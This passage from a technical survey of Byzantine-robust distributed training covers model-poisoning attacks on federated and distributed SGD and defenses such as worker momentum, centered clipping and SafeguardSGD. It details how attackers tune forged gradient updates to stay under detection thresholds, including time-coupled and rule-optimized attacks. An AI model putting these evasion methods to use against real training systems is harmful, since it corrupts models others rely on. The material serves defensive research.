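In the experiments, 25 workers trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and the attack began after some normal training. Krum, facing 11 attackers, failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood ε = 10, because it could detect such long vectors as outliers. The median, facing 12, failed for positive ε. It also got stuck when the attackers sent zeros, because with 12 zeros among 25 values, the median is zero in every coordinate where the 13 honest workers' gradients do not all have the same sign.

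Xie, Koyejo and Gupta also explain why earlier tests had missed these failures. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against a very long reversed gradient, which Krum rejects easily. Yin and colleagues had used flipped labels, which probably produced wrong values both above and below the honest ones, so that the errors roughly cancelled. But the new experiments made 44% and 48% of the workers Byzantine, close to the most that the two rules can tolerate, so they provide little evidence about smaller groups of attackers.

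*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both 2019 attacks as ḡ + ζa, where ḡ is an estimate of the true gradient, a is a direction and ζ sets the strength. In *A Little Is Enough*, a is the negative of the vector of standard deviations, though the sign is arbitrary because the noise is roughly symmetric. Inner-product manipulation uses a = −ḡ, so ζ = 1.1 makes the forged vector −0.1ḡ.

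### How small errors add up

An attack is time-coupled if its error is too small to detect at any one step but points the same way every time. For a simple example of the harm this can do, take the loss F(x) = μx²/2, which has its minimum at x = 0 and is shallow when μ is small. The gradient is μx. Suppose the attackers shift the aggregate by −β at every step, so that

ĝ = μx − β.

Descent stops where ĝ is zero, at x = β/μ. With β = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, it stops at x = 10. The true gradient there is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, so a stationarity guarantee with an error floor of 0.01 holds even though x is 10 away from the minimum. If μ is 0.001, descent stops at x = 100, and the squared gradient is still 0.01.

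Random errors of the same size do much less harm. If the error is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability and the step size is 0.1, x fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The loss is then about 0.00025 above its minimum on average, compared with 0.5 at x = 10. Under the constant error, x starts from the minimum, moves at most 0.01 per step, and takes about 1,000 steps to cover 63% of the distance to 10, so a server that examines each round separately is unlikely to detect it. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any rule that ignores past rounds leaves an error of this kind, which is why later methods keep a history for each worker.

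### Attacks optimized against a known rule

The 2019 attacks use simple formulas for the forged vector. An attacker who knows the server's rule can instead search for the vector that does the most damage. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) formulated this search as an optimization problem in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* and applied it to four robust methods. Federated learning is distributed training in which phones or organisations keep their data private and send only model updates. Against Krum, the attack starts from the honest mean and moves against the sign of each coordinate. It begins with a large move and halves it until Krum selects the result.

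The first accepted move is usually not the largest possible one, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr refined the search by moving back and forth in ever smaller steps until the attack finds the largest move that still works. They also tried moving against the mean vector, against the sign of each coordinate, and against the standard deviations, as in *A Little Is Enough*. The attack's goal depends on the aggregation rule. Against Krum, the attack aims to make the server choose a forged vector. Against Multi-Krum, it aims to get all the forged vectors among those the server averages, which leaves the least room for honest ones. Against the median and trimmed mean, it maximises the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean.

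Two further attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, are designed for attackers who don't know the aggregation rule. Min-Max moves the forged vector as far as possible while keeping its distance from every honest vector below the largest distance between two honest vectors. Min-Sum instead keeps the sum of the forged vector's squared distances to the honest vectors below the largest such sum for any honest vector. This stricter limit keeps the forged vector closer to the honest ones, which tends to work better against Krum and Bulyan.

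The next table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, by the AlexNet network on CIFAR-10. Ten of the 50 workers were malicious and saw all the honest workers' gradients.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang and colleagues | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Optimized for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 21.8 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 12.6 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
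| Bulyan | 66.9% | 12.3 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 15.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.9 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

With only 5% of the workers, the optimized attack reduced the accuracy of models trained with Krum to chance. Keeping the aggregation rule secret from the attacker helped little, because Min-Max or Min-Sum, which don't require knowledge of the rule, came within a few points of the optimized attack against Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the median. Hiding the honest workers' gradients also helped little, except with Bulyan, where the accuracy loss from the optimized attack fell from 45.6 to 34.6 points.

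No single attack direction worked best in every case. On MNIST, pushing against the mean vector raised Krum's accuracy by 4.7 points, while pushing against the signs lowered it by 24.1 points. An aggregation rule that withstands one direction may therefore fail against another with the same budget. The attackers could find the best direction in advance by simulating a small training run on their own data.

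The forged vectors all deviate from the honest ones in the same direction, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's divide-and-conquer defense uses this to detect them. The server picks a random subset of coordinates, finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, and removes the vectors that lie furthest out along it. It repeats this several times, then averages the vectors that were never removed. On the CIFAR-10 task in the table, the most damaging attack they found, which was designed against this defense, lowered accuracy by 6.1 points. Their proof that the server removes the forged vectors assumes that all honest workers draw on the same data.

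### Stronger attacks, 2024–2026

An attack that maximizes the damage in each round separately can lose its effect when forged updates from different rounds cancel out. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) trained on MNIST with a trimmed mean and measured how often the forged updates changed sign from one round to the next. In the attack by Fang and colleagues, only about 10% of the coordinates changed sign per round during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error stayed high. The share later rose above 40%, the forged updates cancelled out, and the model recovered.

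The PoisonedFL attack is time-coupled. It picks a random sign for every parameter at the start and pushes the model in that direction in every round. The attackers see only the shared model that the server sends out. They use a statistical test to check whether the model has been moving in the chosen direction, and if it hasn't, they assume that the server is filtering out their updates and make them smaller. PoisonedFL defeated eight defenses and in many cases reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing. A server could look for workers whose signs never change, but the attackers can avoid detection by randomly flipping a small share of the signs, which weakens the attack only slightly.

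*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removed the need for attackers to communicate. Each attacker computes an honest update and moves it in the opposite direction. It bases the distance on how much the shared model has changed between past rounds, since late in training these changes are about as large as the differences between honest updates. Mouri and colleagues report that XFED outperformed earlier attacks in almost all cases when 20% of the workers were malicious.

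Their CIFAR-10 results are more mixed. XFED cost 63 points against clipped clustering, one of the newer defenses, where *A Little Is Enough* cost less than 7. Against the older rules it had no clear lead:

- With the trimmed mean, XFED cost 51 points and the attack by Fang and colleagues 52.
- With the median, XFED cost 26 points and PoisonedFL 38.
- With Multi-Krum, XFED and *A Little Is Enough* each cost about 22.

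None of the attacks lowered accuracy by 10 points or more against FLTrust, in which the server compares updates with a gradient it computes on its own small trusted dataset. Mouri and colleagues object that holding such data goes against the principle of federated learning. An organisation that trains on public text could easily supply it, however.

The two 2019 attacks remain standard tests. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) used both, along with Min-Max and Min-Sum, and found that its method failed when the aggregation rule it relied on failed. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) still lists both among the state-of-the-art attacks. In its tests, the inner-product attackers try several strengths each round and keep the one that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest mean.

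*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) uses an easier test in its main experiments. The attackers shift each coordinate by only z = 0.1 standard deviations, which the paper calls a mild setting, compared with 1 or 1.5 in the original *A Little Is Enough* experiments. The paper also includes a harder test in which the attackers query the aggregation rule four times before choosing what to send. A claim that a method withstands *A Little Is Enough* therefore means little unless it includes z and the number of attackers.

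### How many workers an attacker can control

In most of these experiments, the attacker controls at least a fifth of the workers. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that this is unrealistic for federated learning on phones. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% would control 250 million phones. Buying that many at about $25 each would cost over $6 billion. Hijacking other people's phones would mean evading malware detection for months, and criminals with that access could make more money from bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might control that many phones, but would probably control the server too, and then no aggregation rule would help.

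In "Back to the Drawing Board" (2022), Shejwalkar et al. consulted practitioners and put the realistic limit at 0.01% of devices for attackers who send arbitrary updates and 0.1% for those who only corrupt training data. At these levels, the best attacks on robust rules reduced accuracy by no more than about one point on three datasets. They also ran a slow attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of devices sending forged updates. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while a plain average with a limit on the length of each update lost less than 5%. They conclude that limiting update length is enough in production.

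The evidence for going without a defense is weaker. With plain averaging and 0.01% of devices compromised, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase. For FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, Shejwalkar and colleagues report a drop from 83.4% to 73.4% in one place and a drop of about two points in another. They also say that a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter commercially, so some of these losses are serious by their own standard.

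The low damage also depends on how many devices the server samples. In their experiments, it picked 25 to 50 per round. If 0.01% of devices are compromised, a sample of 50 includes a compromised device in about 0.5% of rounds. But they note that production systems may sample up to 5,000 devices per round. About 39% of rounds would then include at least one compromised device, and one is enough to ruin a plain average.

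Later researchers dispute these limits. Xie, Fang and Gong point out that an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop instead of breaking into real ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that the operator prevents fake accounts, so which side is right depends on how well operators verify devices. Mouri and colleagues argue that malware could infect real phones, each of which would then attack on its own, without a botnet to coordinate them. The attacker would still have to infect many phones, since 20% of a million is 200,000.

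The objection applies less to small groups. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks unlikely in federations of up to 100 banks or hospitals, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their systems. Open training runs also have few participants, but they have no such contracts. In a run the size of Agora, 20% is 66 machines, which one person could rent.

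## Using each worker's history, 2020 onward

A shift of one standard deviation that is hard to notice in a single gradient becomes easy to notice in the average of a hundred. From 2020 onward, researchers used this to defend against the hidden attacks of 2019. In some methods, each worker averages its own gradients over many rounds and sends the average. In others, the server keeps a running total of each worker's gradients and excludes workers whose totals drift away from the rest.

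### Why the server needs to know who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that some record of this kind is necessary. They call a method permutation-invariant if shuffling the workers' labels, separately in every round, never changes its output. Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both medians have this property, because they use only the current round's vectors and treat all workers alike. A server that averages its own past updates has it too, since shuffling the labels doesn't change those updates. For every such method there is a strongly convex loss, with curvature μ, on which the expected final loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of order

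δσ²/μ,

however long training runs. The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log T) Byzantine workers, a number that grows very slowly with T.

The proof constructs two problems in which the server receives the same messages. In a numerical example with 1,000 workers, σ = 1 and μ = 0.01, the first problem has loss μx²/2 − 0.2x and every worker is honest. Each worker sends μx with probability 0.96 and μx − 5 with probability 0.04, which is correct on average, so about 40 workers send the rare value each round. In the second problem the loss is μx²/2, the honest workers always send exactly μx, and 240 workers are Byzantine. Each round, the Byzantine workers draw a random number from the distribution of how many workers send the rare value in the first problem. That many of them send μx − 5, and the others send μx.

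Without labels, the server can't tell the two problems apart. The first loss has its minimum at x = 20 and the second at x = 0. If training ends halfway, at x = 10, the loss is 0.5 above its minimum in both problems, and any other end point is worse in one of them. As in the earlier example of a constant shift, a smaller μ increases the excess loss but doesn't change the size of the gradient at the halfway point, which is 0.1 here. The construction therefore also gives an error floor of order δσ² on the squared gradient norm.

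With labels, the difference between the two problems soon shows. After 100 rounds, all but about 17 of the 1,000 workers in the first problem will have sent the rare value at least once, whereas 760 workers in the second will never have sent it.

### Worker momentum

Without a history, the server could shrink the attackers' hiding place by asking for larger mini-batches. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, calculate that the batch size would have to grow in proportion to T. A run of 10,000 steps would then need on the order of 100 million gradients from each worker. Worker momentum reduces the noise by reusing gradients that the worker has already computed. Each honest worker keeps a running average,

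mᵢ ← αgᵢ + (1 − α)mᵢ,

and sends mᵢ in place of its latest gradient gᵢ. The server applies a robust rule to these averages.

Suppose for the moment that x hardly moves. The gradient from k rounds ago has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ in the average, and the noise in different rounds is independent, so the variance of mᵢ settles at

α²σ²(1 + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)⁴ + …) = σ²·α/(2 − α).

With α = 0.1 this variance is about 0.053σ², a standard deviation of 0.23σ. Averaging does not shrink a constant shift, so a shift of one σ, which was unremarkable among raw gradients, is now about 4.4 standard deviations from the honest mean, or about 14 with α = 0.01. Byzantine workers can ignore the instruction to average, but to stay within one standard deviation they have to cut their shift to 0.23σ with α = 0.1, or 0.07σ with α = 0.01.

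Using workers' histories as a defense only works if the attack depends on pushing the same way in every round. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues tested this for the attack from *A Little Is Enough* in *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022). They measured the cosine similarity between the shifts in successive rounds, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. On CIFAR-10, the similarity averaged 0.94 without momentum. When they reversed the sign of the shift in every other round, training with a trimmed mean converged normally.

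El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, say that worker momentum increases the variance but reduces the ratio of variance to norm. Their description differs from the calculation above only in scale. The more common form of momentum, mᵢ ← gᵢ + (1 − α)mᵢ, omits the factor α on the new gradient. With α = 0.1, the variance then rises to 5.3σ², but the gradient becomes ten times as long, so the ratio of variance to squared norm again falls to 0.053 of its old value.

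The experiments on worker momentum covered 736 training configurations, with two attacks and six defenses, and each configuration was run five times. Whenever an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20%, worker momentum raised it again, and in more than 60% of these cases it recovered at least 20%. In a large minority of these cases, the attack still kept much of its effect.

Averaging introduces error because old gradients were computed at old values of x. With α = 0.1, the gradients in mᵢ are nine rounds old on average. Each step moves x by γ times the length of the update, and under L-smoothness the gradient changes by at most L times that distance. The error in mᵢ is therefore at most about Lγ/α times the length of a typical update. This is small only if α is several times larger than Lγ, so smaller steps allow averaging over more rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues set α =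 8Lγ. In their analysis γ shrinks like 1/√T, so the averaging period grows like √T and the noise in the honest workers' messages goes to zero.

### Centered clipping

Worker momentum brings the honest vectors closer together, but the server still needs a rule that makes good use of this. The 2021 paper had shown that Krum and the medians can fail even with every worker honest, so it also introduced a rule of its own, centered clipping. The server starts from a reference point v, by default the previous round's aggregate, and computes

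v ← v + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − v)·min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

A vector within distance τ of v contributes its full difference from v. If a vector is further away, the server shortens the difference to length τ but keeps its direction. One worker can therefore move the result by at most τ/n, and b Byzantine workers together by at most δτ. The server can repeat the step from the new v, though one step was usually enough in the experiments. The computation time grows linearly with n.

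The seven numbers used earlier are five honest values averaging 1.02 and two forged values of 100. With v = 1 and τ = 0.5, the honest values are all within 0.5 of v, so they stay unchanged, while each 100 counts as 1.5. One step gives about 1.16, close to the trimmed mean's 1.17, without discarding any honest value.

Let ρ² be a bound on the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. A large τ lets the Byzantine workers add a squared error of up to about δ²τ², while a small τ shortens many honest vectors, which can bias the result by a squared error of order ρ⁴/τ². Setting τ to about ρ/√δ balances the two errors, and both are then of order δρ². Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no aggregation rule can do better than order δρ² in general, so centered clipping is optimal up to a constant.

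The constant, however, is very large. For δ up to 0.1, they prove that after l steps from a starting point v₀ the expected squared distance to the honest mean is at most

3(9.7δ)ˡ·E‖v₀ − m̄‖² + 4000δρ²,

where m̄ is the honest mean. At δ = 0.1 the first factor is 0.97ˡ, so each step is guaranteed to remove only 3% of the initial error, and the second term is 400ρ². A server that picked one honest vector at random would do better than that. They did not try to optimise the constants, and left a smaller constant and a larger range of δ to later work.

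### The nonconvex rates

Worker momentum and a robust rule together remove the error floor, and the one-step inequality from the first section shows why. With momentum, the squared distance ρ² between honest workers' messages is about 2ασ². A rule whose squared error is at most cδρ² therefore adds an error of about 2cδασ². The noise left in the honest average is of order ασ²/n. Since α is a multiple of Lγ, both terms are now proportional to the step size. Leaving out constants, the average squared gradient norm is at most

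(F(x₀) − F*)/(γT) + Lγσ²(1/n + cδ).

For rules that look at one round at a time, the second part of the error stayed the same however small γ was. Here a step size proportional to 1/√T makes everything vanish, and the result is a rate of order

√((σ²/T)(1/n + δ)),

where the loss at the start, L and c count as constants. The theorem holds for any aggregation rule with the cδρ² property, and Farhadkhani and colleagues later proved convergence for momentum combined with a broad class of rules.

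The term 1/n reflects the usual benefit of sharing work among n machines, and with δ = 0 the rate is the best possible for SGD. The term δ comes from not knowing which workers are honest, and adding workers doesn't reduce it if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, 1/n + δ is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so reaching a given accuracy takes about 11 times as many steps as it would with none. Doubling the numbers of honest and Byzantine workers lowers the sum only to 0.105. Training with more Byzantine workers also requires smaller steps and longer averaging.

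These comparisons leave out c. If c = 4,000, then 1/n + cδ is about 400 in this example, while the corresponding term for a single honest worker training alone is 1. So although the theorem shows that the error goes to zero, it doesn't show that these 100 workers train faster than one honest worker.

A refinement called momentum-based variance reduction corrects for stale gradients. At each step, a worker computes the gradient of the same mini-batch at both the old and the new x, and adds the difference to its running average, which brings the old gradients approximately up to date. The worker can then average for longer without falling behind. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a rate of order

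(Lσ√(cδ + 1/n)/T)^(2/3).

Reducing the squared gradient norm to 0.0001 takes about 100 million steps at a rate of T^(−1/2) and about one million at T^(−2/3), ignoring constants. The faster method computes two gradients per step instead of one, and its proof requires a stronger form of smoothness, which applies to the gradients of random mini-batches and not just to their average.

### Tests of momentum and clipping

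Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and mini-batches of 32. They compared centered clipping with Krum, the trimmed mean and the two medians. Five workers were Byzantine in the *A Little Is Enough*, bit-flipping and label-flipping attacks, and 11 in the inner-product manipulation attack. Momentum generally helped every rule, and more momentum made training more stable. Centered clipping was best in almost all cases, and against *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation it performed almost as well as training without attackers. It worked in these tests with 20% and 44% Byzantine workers, although the proof covers at most 10%.

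But the attacks in these tests were not designed to defeat centered clipping. Özfatura and colleagues designed one that was, called relocated orthogonal perturbation. It exploits the rule's reference point, which is the server's previous update and which any worker can calculate from two successive models and the step size. Earlier attacks place forged vectors near the current honest mean, and if that mean is far from the reference point, the server shortens them. The new attack places them near the reference point instead, and clipping leaves them unchanged if they are within τ of it.

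Clipping depends only on distance, so the attackers can choose any direction. They start with a vector of all ones and subtract its component along the recent update, which leaves a vector perpendicular to the update. Momentum makes the update change slowly, so the attack points in almost the same direction every round. With five attackers among 25 workers, each adding a vector of length 1, the aggregate shifts by 0.2 per round. The shifted aggregate becomes the reference point for the next round.

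A check on angles wouldn't catch the forged vectors either, because they were closer in direction to the previous update than the honest mean was. With τ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, their cosine similarity to that update averaged 0.77, compared with 0.2 for the honest mean.

In a setup similar to the 2021 tests, with five Byzantine workers out of 25, the attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy under centered clipping by nearly 35%. This was with α = 0.01, the momentum setting that had previously protected best. The reduction was 40% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, but only 5–7% on Fashion-MNIST, a simpler set of clothing pictures. The attack also harmed the trimmed mean and the geometric median. These results are consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover 20% Byzantine workers, but they show that the good results of 2021 depended on which attacks were tested.

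Özfatura and colleagues respond by making the reference point hard to predict. In sequential centered clipping, the server sorts workers by the angle between their vectors and the reference point, and clusters similar ones together. It then forms small groups by drawing one worker at random from each cluster. It clips the average of the first group, moves the reference point, and goes on to the next group. Colluding workers tend to be in the same cluster and therefore in different groups, and they don't know which reference point will apply to them. With α = 0.1, this came close to the accuracy of training without an attack. The protection weakens if the attackers spread over several clusters, because some groups will then contain more than one of them.

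### Excluding workers with accumulated evidence

Momentum makes attackers easier to detect, but the server never identifies them, so it treats a worker that has misbehaved for 1,000 rounds like any other. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced SafeguardSGD, in which the server removes such workers. The server adds up each worker's gradients over a window of time. Honest workers' totals differ only through random noise, which grows like √t after t rounds, while an attacker's constant shift grows like t. If the noise in each round has length 1 and the shift has length 0.3, their totals are about equal after ten rounds, at 3.2 and 3, but after 1,000 rounds they are 32 and 300.

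In each round the server does the following:

1. It updates every remaining worker's total.
2. It looks for a worker whose total is within a threshold of the totals of more than half of all workers, and takes that total as a median.
3. It removes every worker whose total is more than twice the threshold from the median.
4. It updates the model with the plain average of the remaining workers' gradients.

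The threshold is proportional to the square root of the window's length. To escape saddle points, the full algorithm uses both a short and a long window, each with its own threshold, and adds a little random noise to the updates. If the goal is only to find a point with a small gradient, one window and no added noise are enough.

The server doesn't need to catch every attacker. The window lasts for about 1/γ rounds, during which x moves so little that the true gradient is nearly constant. The damage then depends mainly on the sum of the attackers' errors over the window, and anyone whose sum is large enough to matter crosses the threshold. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that the gradient norm falls to ε after a number of rounds of order

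(δ² + 1/n)(F(x₀) − F*)/ε⁴,

apart from logarithmic factors. In terms of the squared gradient norm this is a rate of √((δ² + 1/n)/T), which has δ² where worker momentum has δ. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, δ² + 1/n is 0.02 and δ + 1/n is 0.11. As long as fewer than √n workers are Byzantine, they cost at most a constant factor.

The better rate relies on a stronger assumption, that every honest gradient is within a fixed distance of the true one. This helps in the sketch of centered clipping because, if every honest vector is within ρ of the reference point, the server can set τ = ρ without shortening any of them, and the squared error is at most of order δ²ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues object that such a limit is unlikely to hold in practice and excludes even Gaussian noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that they can relax it to allow larger errors if the probability of an error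 falls rapidly with its size. Their theorem still does not cover heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are less rare.

The SafeguardSGD experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. Training on the honest workers alone gave 91.7% accuracy. Krum can't tolerate four Byzantine workers out of ten, so the paper's table shows its results with three.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum (three Byzantine) |
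|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough*, 0.3 standard deviations | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 22.4% |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 22.0% | 59.7% | 70.9% |
| Flipped labels | 92.4% | 31.9% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4% | 29.4% | 74.4% | 79.3% |
| Reversed gradients × 0.6 | 89.3% | 21.4% | 23.1% | 28.7% |
| Reversed gradients × 0.7 | 92.1% | 21.6% | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last two attacks targeted SafeguardSGD itself. At a strength of 0.6, the attackers stayed just below the thresholds and the server caught none of them, but accuracy fell by only 2.4 points. Six honest gradients and four multiplied by −0.6 average to 0.36 times the true gradient, so the model still moved in the right direction, but more slowly. At 0.7, the server caught some of the attackers and accuracy recovered. The damage was greater on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 60.0% under the 0.6 attack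 and about 68% under *A Little Is Enough*. The coordinate-wise median did badly even against flipped labels, a mild attack, so part of its accuracy loss probably comes from the rule's own errors.

To set SafeguardSGD's thresholds, Allen-Zhu and colleagues first had to run the task on a worker known to be honest, which an open training run may not have. The server could also permanently remove an honest worker by mistake, so they tested a version that readmits all workers every six passes through the data. This version maintained good accuracy under the *A Little Is Enough* attack.

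### Detection without a server

Decentralized training has no server, and each machine exchanges models with its neighbours in a network. Robust methods for this setting usually leave an error floor. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) remove this floor in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* by identifying the Byzantine machines once, early in training, and then ignoring them.

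Training starts with a warm-up phase, in which the machines run an existing robust method until their models nearly agree. Each machine then takes some data that it has not used, splits them into two halves, and sends its neighbours a gradient computed on each half. A machine that receives these pairs forms a robust average ĝ of the first gradients and gives every neighbour j the score

Sⱼ = (gⱼ⁽¹⁾ − ĝ)ᵀ Ω (gⱼ⁽²⁾ − ĝ),

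where Ω is a matrix that adjusts for scale. For an honest neighbour, both differences are nearly pure noise and are independent of each other, so the score is as likely to be negative as positive. A neighbour with bad data deviates in the same direction both times, which gives a large positive score.

Each machine also uses the symmetry of the honest scores to choose a cutoff, r. If 20 neighbours score above r and one scores below −r, probably about one of the 20 is honest, so cutting off all 20 would have an error rate of about 5%. The machine picks the lowest r that keeps this estimated rate within a chosen limit, and cuts the incoming links from all neighbours that score r or more. This doesn't require knowing the exact distribution of the scores, which is hard to work out for models with many parameters.

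After the cuts, the machines use ordinary decentralized SGD, adjusted for links that now run in only one direction. Zhang and colleagues prove a rate of order 1/√((n − b)T) for the squared gradient norm, the same as if the Byzantine machines were absent. Their bound does not include the δ term that no rule could avoid in the 2021 analysis.

It disappears because the attackers in this model are much weaker. All honest machines draw their data from one distribution, and each Byzantine machine draws from a different one, which must be different enough to stand out from the noise. An attacker who shifts gradients by a small fraction of the noise does not meet this condition. The theorem also does not cover an attacker who behaves well until the detection phase ends, since there is no second check. The method is therefore better suited to machines with persistently bad data than to an attacker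 who waits.

### When the Byzantine workers change

If the attackers can take over different workers in every round, the lower bound applies even to methods that keep a history. Dorfman and colleagues asked what happens when the set of compromised workers changes less often, as might happen when machines fail from time to time or volunteers come and go.

Long memory becomes a weakness when workers can switch between Byzantine and honest, because a worker that has turned honest again still sends a running average contaminated by its earlier behaviour. Dorfman and colleagues describe an attack in which the Byzantine workers contaminate one group's averages, then move to another group before the effect has faded. With α of order 1/√T, contamination lasts for about √T rounds, so about √T changes are enough to bias all the workers' averages at once. SafeguardSGD can handle changes between its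 windows but not inside one, and its longer window lasts for about T^(5/8) rounds. In a run of a million rounds, the contamination would last for about 1,000 rounds and SafeguardSGD's longer window for about 5,600.

Their own method, DynaBRO, obtains nearly all its noise reduction within a single round. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Every worker computes 2ᴶ gradients at the same x. Write Aⱼ for the robust aggregate when each worker averages 2ʲ gradients, so that A₀ uses one gradient per worker. The update is

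ĝ = A₀ + 2ᴶ(A_J − A_{J−1}),

or just A₀ in the rare case that 2ᴶ is greater than T.

The factor 2ᴶ cancels the probability of drawing J, so on average the corrections add up to (A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁) + …. The intermediate terms cancel, and the expected update equals the expected aggregate for the largest batch allowed. In a run of a million rounds, the update has the same average error as if every worker had used 524,288 gradients, although a worker computes only about 20 per round on average. Individual updates are noisier, but their noise averages out over time, whereas a constant bias does not.

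Changes between rounds now do no harm, because nothing carries over from one round to the next. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which lets the attackers change after every gradient. A worker can still turn Byzantine partway through a round, and the factor 2ᴶ could then greatly magnify the error. The server therefore checks whether A_J and A_{J−1} are as close as honest noise would make them, and uses A₀ alone if they aren't. With this check, and assuming bounded noise, DynaBRO nearly keeps the convergence rate for fixed attackers as long as no more than about √T rounds contain mid-round changes. Beyond that, the error bound rises in proportion to the number of such rounds.

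Dorfman and colleagues compared DynaBRO with worker momentum on MNIST, giving both the same total number of gradients. Eight of 17 workers were Byzantine and sent reversed gradients, and a new random set of workers became Byzantine every K rounds. The server used a trimmed mean. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable for every K they tried, from 5 upward. Momentum with α = 0.01, which averages over about 100 rounds, failed at K = 100. Momentum with α = 0.1, which averages over about ten, still did well at K = 20.

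On CIFAR-10, Dorfman and colleagues let each of 25 workers turn Byzantine at random for a fixed number of rounds, so attackers were sometimes the majority. When about a tenth of the workers were Byzantine at a time, momentum with α = 0.1 did slightly better than DynaBRO. When more than a third were Byzantine on average, DynaBRO did much better. They ran these experiments without the check on A_J and A_{J−1}, so the results don't test the part of the method that deals with changes within a round. They left open whether a similar check could protect worker momentum.

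## One measure for all aggregation rules, 2022–2026

Before 2022, researchers could not tell from the published theorems whether Krum, a median or the trimmed mean was the most robust rule, because each theorem used a different measure of robustness. Krum's bound was a multiple of the gradient noise, the trimmed mean's required sub-exponential gradients, and centered clipping's depended on the distances between honest vectors. A smaller bound could result from a better rule, a stronger assumption about the data or a different measure.

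From 2022 onward, researchers asked how far a rule's output can be from the average of the honest vectors, relative to how much those vectors differ. They separately asked how an error of that size affects training.

### From resilient averaging to κ-robustness

Farhadkhani and colleagues defined resilient averaging in 2022. It requires the distance between the output and the honest average to be at most λ times the largest distance between any two honest vectors. For the five honest values used earlier (0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4), the largest distance is 0.7. A single unusual honest worker can make this distance much larger.

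In another 2022 paper, Karimireddy and colleagues defined agnostic robust aggregation, which uses average distances. The definition keeps the error limit cδρ² from their 2021 momentum theorem, but an agnostic rule must meet this limit without knowing ρ, the bound on the distance between honest vectors. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* points out that centered clipping, as analyzed in 2021, is not agnostic because its clipping radius τ depends on ρ.

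Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the definition that most later work uses. An aggregation rule A is κ-robust if

‖A(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − b)) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ_S‖², summed over i in S,

for all vectors g₁, …, gₙ and every set S of n − b of them, where ḡ_S is the average of the vectors in S. The expression that κ multiplies is the variance of the vectors in S. The inequality has to hold for every S because any n − b workers could be the honest ones. It involves no probability, so it applies equally to Gaussian noise, heavy-tailed noise and fixed gradients. Allouah and colleagues prove that a rule whose κ is of order b/n also satisfies both 2022 definitions.

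The five honest values have a mean of 1.02 and a variance of about 0.054. When two attackers sent 100, Krum returned 0.9, the median 1.1 and the trimmed mean about 1.17. Their squared errors from the honest mean are 0.27, 0.12 and 0.40 times the variance. These ratios describe one attack on one set of numbers, whereas κ has to cover the worst case.

### No rule gets below b/(n − 2b)

Let n − b workers send 0 and the other b send 1. If the workers that sent 0 are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so a κ-robust rule has to return exactly 0. But the honest workers might instead be the b that sent 1 together with n − 2b of those that sent 0. Their average is then b/(n − b) and their variance is b(n − 2b)/(n − b)². The rule still returns 0, because it receives the same messages, and its squared error is b²/(n − b)². Dividing the squared error by the variance gives

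κ ≥ b/(n − 2b).

Allouah and colleagues prove that this limit holds for every aggregation rule. With 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, the limit is 4/12 = 1/3. With nine Byzantine workers it is 4.5, and when half the workers are Byzantine it becomes infinite, which agrees with the earlier proof that no method works without an honest majority.

### Proved values for the known rules

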